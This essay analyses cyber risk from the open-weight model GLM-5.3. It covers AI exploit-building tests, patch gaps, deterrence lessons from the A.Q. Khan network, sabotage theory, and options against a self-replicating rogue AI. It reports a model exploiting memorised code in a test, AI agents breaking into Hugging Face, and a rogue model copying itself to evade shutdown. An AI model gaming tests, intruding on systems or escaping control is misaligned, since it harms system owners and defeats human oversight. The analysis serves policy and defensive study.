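The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out an entire cyberattack. It built 13 scenarios from real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

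"At least once" is a generous standard. It suits an attacker who can keep trying, but in a real network each failed attempt may alert somebody. The model's skill at finding flaws may also be lower than some tests suggest. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous, but that wouldn't help it find a flaw that had been in the code all along.

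### Attacks on published fixes

The tests that matter most for defenders concern the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its installation on users' machines. Open-source developers usually put a fix in their public code first, include it in a release days or weeks later, and then wait for users to install it. Anybody can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, though this used to take scarce experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

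In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much AI shortens the time between a published fix and an exploit, in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public.) They gave Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. The model produced exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The median time between a fix's publication and its appearance in a Firefox release was 19 days.

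They then tried 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, so the model had to work from the finished program. It again produced eight complete exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those and turned one rated "unlikely" into a complete exploit. Ratings that assume a human attacker may now mislead the people who use them to decide which updates to install first.

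Both experiments were easier than a real attack. The Firefox code ran separately from the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Mythos Preview was also a closed model that few people could use.

In October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.3 and the complete Firefox browser. They used only information that was public when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

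This is the clearest demonstration so far that an open-weight model has made exploits cheap to build. Firefox was releasing roughly one version a week, so building an exploit for each new version would cost an attacker about $52,000 a year. If each exploit took two days to build, the attacker would have a working one five days out of seven.

But a real attacker would have had other costs and difficulties. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is strong evidence of Chrome's safety, since better instructions or a better open-weight model might succeed.

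Attackers could already move quickly without GLM-5.3. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code, fixed a critical flaw on 17 August. Attackers were exploiting it about two days after the disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. Z.ai had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights at that point.

### How much is a head start worth?

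Defenders with Mythos Preview had a little under five months before GLM-5.3 became downloadable. The patch gap reduces the value of such a head start.

Suppose maintainers need a month to fix each flaw and, as in the EternalBlue example, half of the users who are still exposed install the fix each month. If defenders have a five-month head start, a flaw they find after one month would still affect 12.5% of users when attackers get the model. A flaw found after three months would affect 50%, and one found after four months would affect everyone, because its fix would come out that same day.

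Publishing a fix may also leave users who don't install it worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. A programme that finds thousands of flaws therefore protects self-updating phones and browsers much more than industrial machinery or medical devices with fixed maintenance dates. Leaving the flaws alone would hardly be better, because attackers with a similar model can find them too.

Even well-managed computers are now slow to update by comparison. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Z.ai's two-week delay was shorter than the 19 days that a typical Firefox fix had been waiting for release. The delay could have helped the launch partners check their own systems, but it could not have helped most of the people who use their software.

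Shortening the patch gap makes every later head start more valuable. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Secrecy helps less once the update is out, because a model can compare the old and new versions of the program, as the Windows experiment showed. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting important components in safer programming languages to remove whole classes of flaw, which is also the aim of formal verification.

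### The wave of flaws in October

In the second half of October, so many critical flaws became public that people began to call it "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run code on a server remotely. Details leaked before the fixes were ready, so the maintainers had to schedule an emergency release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The fixes came out on 21 October. Palo Alto Networks, a maker of network security equipment, reported that attackers were using the flaws against control pages its customers had left open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

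GitLab fixed another flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The volunteers behind the operating system Alpine Linux installed the new GitLab version but were still vulnerable, because part of the problem was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on, rather than in GitLab itself. They discovered this after someone tried to break in, and rebuilt the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). Statistics on how many users have installed an update would miss cases like this.

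Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists several other incidents from the same week, which had little in common. In one, somebody posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. In another, attackers inserted a password stealer into a release of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The Indian company eMudhra, which issues the certificates that prove a website's identity, had used trivially guessable keys, including the number 4. These last details come from Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written summary of an AI newsletter.

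On 19 November, PHP's maintainers fixed another flaw that the October updates had left open. A security company had found it and told them, according to The Hacker News' *phpAfterShell Explained* (2026).

### Did open-weight models cause any of this?

No public evidence appears to connect PHP2Shell or the GitLab flaws to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model. The wave came about two months after the weights were released, which is consistent with a link but equally consistent with other explanations. Glasswing's members had been searching since April, OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak, and closed models were improving quickly. In the eMudhra case, the researcher who broke the keys credited Claude, a closed model.

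A rise in disclosures is also a poor measure of attacks, because the people who report flaws are mostly trying to get them fixed, while criminals and spies have reason to keep theirs secret. Much of the October wave could therefore be flaws reported so that they could be fixed, although the attacks through PHP2Shell did cause harm.

Two cases link open AI tools somewhat more closely to actual attacks. Microsoft attributed a break-in at the software company ConnectWise to a group aligned with China, according to Le Fil IA. The group used an openly available program for running AI hacking agents against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But such agent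 software can often run on either open or closed models, so neither case establishes that the attackers used open weights. The attack on Taiwan also came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the warnings had been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, its weights had been public for over a month, and little appeared to have changed. He also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought the increase in cyberattacks would have looked like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

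Lambert later collected examples of the predictions he meant. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Wiblin's prediction can turn out to be false within a year or so, but Anthropic's statement about what could happen is compatible with almost any outcome.

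Others expected gradual damage. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months, which is close to what the patch-gap tests imply. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back the criminal economy, so an AI agent that speeds up many tasks could change it deeply. On that view, the danger comes from models that criminals can run privately, even if they are less capable than Mythos. A Lawfare article calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on strengthening their own and companies' defences.

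The October wave followed. On the 30th, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that the word understates the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He now expects an expensive change in how software companies work. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, an attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the malicious page.

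Lambert's original comparison doesn't account for defenders' head start, and neither does his qualification. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 became available. If the Mythos weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had them from the first day, before defenders had used the model to fix any flaws. The calm in September therefore can't show that an April leak would have done little harm, and it may be partly due to Glasswing.

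By Anthropic's own figures, GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did, and its weak safeguards have not stopped anyone. Pessimists have more trouble explaining why hundreds of thousands of downloads have not led to a disaster. If access to such a model were enough to cause one, it probably would have happened by now. More likely, attackers also need things that a downloaded model mostly doesn't provide, such as a way to reach victims, people to launder the money and a way to avoid arrest.

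### What three months of evidence can settle

The tests leave little doubt that an open-weight model can find serious flaws and turn published fixes into exploits for about the price of a laptop. Events in the months since GLM-5.3's release are also strong evidence against the prediction of an immediate collapse, but they provide much less evidence about whether the model has caused a moderate number of additional attacks.

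Many attacks, especially spying, stay hidden for a long time. Even when a victim discovers one, they may find no sign of which model the attacker used. Anthropic has been able to publish reports on criminals and spies who misused Claude because their requests went through its servers. Nobody can write a similar report about a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a criminal's own machines.

A rough calculation shows how many serious attacks with GLM-5.3 could have occurred without any being publicly attributed to it. Suppose that victims discover half of all break-ins within three months, and that investigators can publicly name the model in one out of ten of those. If attacks with GLM-5.3 had occurred at a steady rate over the past three months, victims would have discovered about 28% of them so far, and investigators would have publicly tied about 2.8% to the model. The chance that the public had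 heard of none would be 43% if there had been 30 serious attacks, and about one in 5,000 if there had been 300. The assumed rates are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the lack of public attributions is good evidence against hundreds of serious attacks and almost no evidence against dozens.

The gains to defenders also make it harder to judge the effect of GLM-5.3. If the model doubled the number of attempted break-ins while the fixes made since April halved the share that succeeded, the number of successful break-ins would stay the same. An observer might conclude that the model was harmless, when the result depended on a great deal of defensive work. This matters for what governments do next, because the calm would last only as long as people kept funding that work. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained in October,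 and he takes this as a sign that the system is working. It could equally mean that the system has little spare capacity.

Companies that investigate break-ins could provide better evidence by recording any signs of which model the attackers used and publishing the totals. Researchers could also compare how quickly attackers exploit the flaws that new fixes reveal, before and after each open-weight release, using products whose users update at different speeds. They would have to work fast, before another capable model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, before anyone could measure what GLM-5.3 had done, and its early test results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of hacking.

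## Can known holders be deterred or stopped?

A government may know who has a stolen model that is not yet public, though nobody can threaten the unknown people who downloaded GLM-5.3. If it knows the holders, it can try to arrest them, cut off their money, bargain with them or sabotage their computers. The best historical test of such pressure is the campaign against A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold nuclear equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The campaign shut down the network and ended Libya's weapons programme, but investigators never accounted for all the copies of the network's electronic warhead designs.

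### Breaking the Khan network

Iranian officials paid Khan's network about $3 million for centrifuge designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, according to openDemocracy. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran struggled to build them from the drawings, so it later bought machines and parts.

Libya tried to buy a whole uranium enrichment plant from A.Q. Khan's network. It ordered 5,000 advanced centrifuges, then raised the order to 10,000, according to the UN's nuclear inspectors (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2008). The plant needed about a million parts, many of them from a factory in Malaysia, according to a British defence think tank (RUSI, *AQ Khan Redux*). Over ten years the network sold Libya about $100 million worth of technology, including warhead designs (Los Angeles Times, *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*).

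American and British intelligence services spent several years identifying the network's experts, agents and finances, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by The American Presidency Project. They also had help from inside the network. In *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz describe a $1 million contract that a CIA front company signed in June 2003 with three of the network's Swiss suppliers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco.

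That October, the two services tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts from Malaysia, and German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya. Libya was already negotiating in secret with the United States and Britain, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up its programme. The seizure made it hard for Libya to deny what it had been buying. But Libya also wanted relief from years of sanctions, and the United States had just invaded Iraq, so the seizure was probably only one of several reasons for the decision.

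The timing was fortunate, because Libya had received many components for its 10,000 centrifuges but none of the rotating parts. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him soon after, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000 but was still watching it when the network supplied Libya with documents on weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002. Two specialists who examined the documents called them an excellent starting point for a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Watching a network for longer can reveal more of its members. Investigators can still seize machines that it ships during that time, but they can't be sure of recovering a design or a model file that it sells.

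### Few convictions and missing copies

Albright and Rietz estimate that the Khan network had more than 50 key people, but they name only six who were convicted. Gotthard Lerch, who was responsible for making equipment for the Libyan plant, was sentenced to five and a half years and served two. Two men convicted in South Africa served most of their sentences under house arrest. Malaysia held Khan's right-hand man for four years without charging him.

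One difficulty was that the network had used companies in 13 countries. Another was that the American government pressed Switzerland to go easy on the Tinners to protect its informants. All three pleaded guilty in 2012, and none had to serve any more time in prison.

The CIA paid the Tinner family but did not get its full cooperation. Swiss investigators found designs on the Tinners' computers for warheads smaller and more advanced than the one whose design Libya had bought. The family apparently never told the CIA about these designs, according to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008).

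In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered officials to destroy the evidence, and they destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. Over a year after the order, a prosecutor came across 39 binders of copies in his own office's archive, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009 der Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und der Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte* (2010). The police had made this set in 2006 to save the prosecutors some copying, and everyone had forgotten about it. The government later destroyed the sensitive papers in it too, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

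The Swiss officials wanted to destroy the files, controlled the building and could question everyone who had handled them, but they missed a full set. They had no control over copies abroad. Investigators reportedly found an electronic warhead design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the Tinners' designs, and in 2012 Albright and Rietz wrote that people still suspected the family of keeping some.

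Pressure on the Khan network therefore worked best against goods that someone had to manufacture and ship. It came too late to stop the sales to Iran, whose centrifuge programme at Natanz grew out of Khan's material. The leftover designs were also less dangerous than leftover model weights would be, because someone with stolen weights mainly needs chips, which they can rent. The IAEA concluded that Libya couldn't make weapon components even with the drawings, and Libya had no enriched uranium for a bomb.

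### Which holders can each tool reach?

The table gives rough judgements for a dangerous AI model that has escaped.

| Tool | Rival state | Company | Criminal group | Nobody identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Only agents who travel or live abroad | Strong where courts can reach its staff or assets | Strong if local police cooperate | No use |
| Sanctions and trade blacklists | Raise costs | Strong if it needs foreign customers, banks or chips | Make payments harder | No use |
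| Agreement not to use or pass on the model | Possible, but hard to check | Possible through its government | Not credible | No use |
| Sabotage | Can disrupt large projects, but invites retaliation | Much the same, if its government protects it | Can take servers offline for a while | Only if someone can locate the machines |
| Shutting down networks | Out of proportion | Out of proportion | Out of proportion | Might slow a model that copies itself |

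### Arresting the thief

American law on trade-secret theft covers copying weights without permission fairly well. Prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who in May 2022 began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, about 44 months after the uploads began. Open-weight models would have caught up with a stolen model long before such a verdict.

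For containment, the useful part of a criminal case is the beginning, when police can search a home and seize drives within days. The 87-month sentence that Peter Williams later received did not bring back the exploits he had sold. Such a sentence may discourage other employees, but it is less likely to discourage foreign intelligence officers or gangs whose governments leave them alone.

Trade-secret law also becomes weaker as a leaked model spreads, because it protects only information that is not generally known. People who download the model from a public site may not be breaking that law. Distillation is even harder to prosecute as theft, because the developer deliberately sends the model's answers to the customer. It might be easier to prosecute distillers over the fake identities they use to open accounts.

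### Blacklists and distillation

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu, on its Entity List, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. American exporters need a licence to supply a company on the list, and officials normally refuse. Z.ai sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year later, and it published GLM-5.3 nineteen months after it was added to the Entity List.

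The blacklist may have slowed Z.ai, since nobody knows what the company would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. But it didn't stop Z.ai from developing and publishing a dangerous capability. It was also a poor tool for preventing publication, because it restricted only what Z.ai could buy.

Stronger financial sanctions can freeze a target's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. When the United States sanctioned the exploit broker Operation Zero in February 2026, it relied partly on a 2023 law against people who profit from stolen American trade secrets. The same law could presumably apply to a company that buys stolen model weights. A company with foreign investors and customers has much more to lose from sanctions than a broker that mainly serves the Russian government.

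American developers and officials have mostly responded to distillation with account bans, public accusations and shared warnings. Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from its services in September 2025, but in February 2026 it reported the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so looking for unusually heavy users would miss many of them. Developers have to find signs that thousands of accounts belong to the same customer.

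Moonshot AI was one of the companies that Anthropic accused in February. If the American agencies are right about Kimi K3, the accusation did not deter Moonshot, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only in June, after the White House had also complained. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind the closed models on Raschka's general index. This does not show how much, if at all, the countermeasures slowed Moonshot, but they have not kept it far behind.

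The agencies' advisory carried no penalties. The remote-access rule of November 2026 puts more pressure on Chinese developers because it limits the computing power they can rent abroad. But it applies whether or not they distil anyone's model, so a company can't escape it by stopping distillation. A threat deters better when the target knows how to avoid the penalty.

### What could rival governments promise each other?

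In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Intrusions by Chinese groups fell, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. The promise may have reduced theft for a while, perhaps because the United States had threatened sanctions shortly before.

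If a state promised to delete stolen weights, nobody could verify that every copy was gone. A promise not to use them would be almost as hard to check, because the state can run the model on its own machines. A promise not to pass the weights on would be more realistic, because a state that has stolen a powerful model already has a reason to keep it exclusive and doesn't want terrorists to have it. Publication would be an obvious breach, but a quiet transfer to an ally might go unnoticed.

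In April 2004, after the Khan affair, the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw helping non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That rule would not have stopped Khan's dealings with governments, but a similar one for dangerous model weights would give police in more countries grounds to arrest a seller. It would be difficult to apply while several countries let companies publish powerful models.

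### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage rivals' most dangerous AI projects, and that the fear of this will restrain everyone. In their view, when a state is close to building AI far more capable than anyone else's, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, because the state could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

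They also have the means, since a large AI project is easier to damage than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from spying and covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, to physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. A state that expects such a response should decide that racing ahead isn't worth it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

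The argument is strongest for training. Suppose sabotage destroys 30 days of work on 100,000 chips. At the illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour,

100,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours × $3 = $216 million,

and the project is a month late. But if saboteurs wreck the two servers on which someone runs a stolen model, replacing the 16 chips costs about $480,000 at $30,000 each. The holder can load a backup of the weights onto rented machines the same day. Sabotage here destroys computers that are easy to replace and leaves the capability intact.

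Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, rather than attack everyone who runs a model. They suggest inspections so that rivals can tell the difference. Their argument is about actors building an overwhelming advantage, and someone running a stolen model for a few hacking attacks is not doing that.

The threat of sabotage can also apply to somebody who only runs a model, if the work needs a lot of computing power and rivals can find where it is happening. Automated AI research is one example, even before the holder trains a successor. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. If 16 chips can run 50 copies, as in the earlier hacking example, these would need 3,200 chips, plus more for experiments. Losing a cluster that size would set the holder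 back.

Their ladder lists stealing model weights as a form of covert sabotage, but a theft doesn't disable the original project, and it creates another holder whose security may be worse. Sabotaging a known thief could also spread the model, since a thief who expects to lose the servers may publish the weights first.

The theory also depends on opponents being rational. For terrorists and small pariah states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on the nonproliferation measures that Toner criticises. Those measures have largely failed if such a group or state already has the weights.

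A government can instead tolerate possession of the model and threaten to punish harmful use. This is closer to ordinary deterrence and doesn't require finding every server, but it does require knowing who carried out an attack. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

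### A model that copies itself

Threats of arrest or sanctions cannot deter a model that spreads between computers and runs with nobody in charge. Barnett considers the release of such models almost impossible to reverse. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can enter other organisations' systems, but did not set up independent copies of themselves there.

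The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three options the United States might use, alone and at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. None of them looked reliable.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Even then, ordinary building materials would protect many computers, and data centres might be among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody can know the real effect without trying it. The pulses could badly damage the electricity grid, which would leave people less able to fight a model that survived. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

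**Shutting down the internet.** The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considered interfering with the systems that direct traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main links. The United States has most influence over the directory, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are based there. But stored copies of the directory's records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable model could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would have to cover more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private networks, and Vermeer considers it infeasible. A shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial controls. It would also leave existing copies of the model running, and people would have to coordinate removing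 them without the internet.

Defenders could send other programs after a rogue model. One kind would spread to the machines the model runs on and use up their computing power. Another would find the model and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but still speculative. A program with enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent may itself be hard to control. The defenders would have an advantage in computing power, because they could give their program whole data centres while the rogue model would have to steal what it used.

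Vermeer's scenario is deliberately extreme. Each copy of a large model would need a cluster of powerful chips, either rented or taken over, so cloud companies might notice unpaid bills and unfamiliar workloads. Detection becomes less likely as smaller models become more capable.

Whether finding and closing the copies works depends on how fast they multiply. If authorities shut down a share s of the active copies each week and each survivor then makes g new ones, the number changes by a factor of

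(1 − s)(1 + g)

each week. If every survivor makes one new copy, authorities have to shut down more than half each week just to reduce the total. At 60%, it would take about 31 weeks to get from 1,000 active copies to fewer than one on average. At 40%, the number would grow by 20% a week until the model ran out of chips it could reach. A file stored on a disconnected drive could also start the process again.

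Local action therefore has to be fast. Vermeer suggests that where authorities can identify the machines involved, cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a global measure. Acting quickly requires agreements made before the emergency, because many of the machines would belong to private companies in other countries. Governments and cloud companies could settle who may order a shutdown, what evidence the order requires and who pays if it is a mistake. They could also decide which hospitals and other essential services need backup computing elsewhere.
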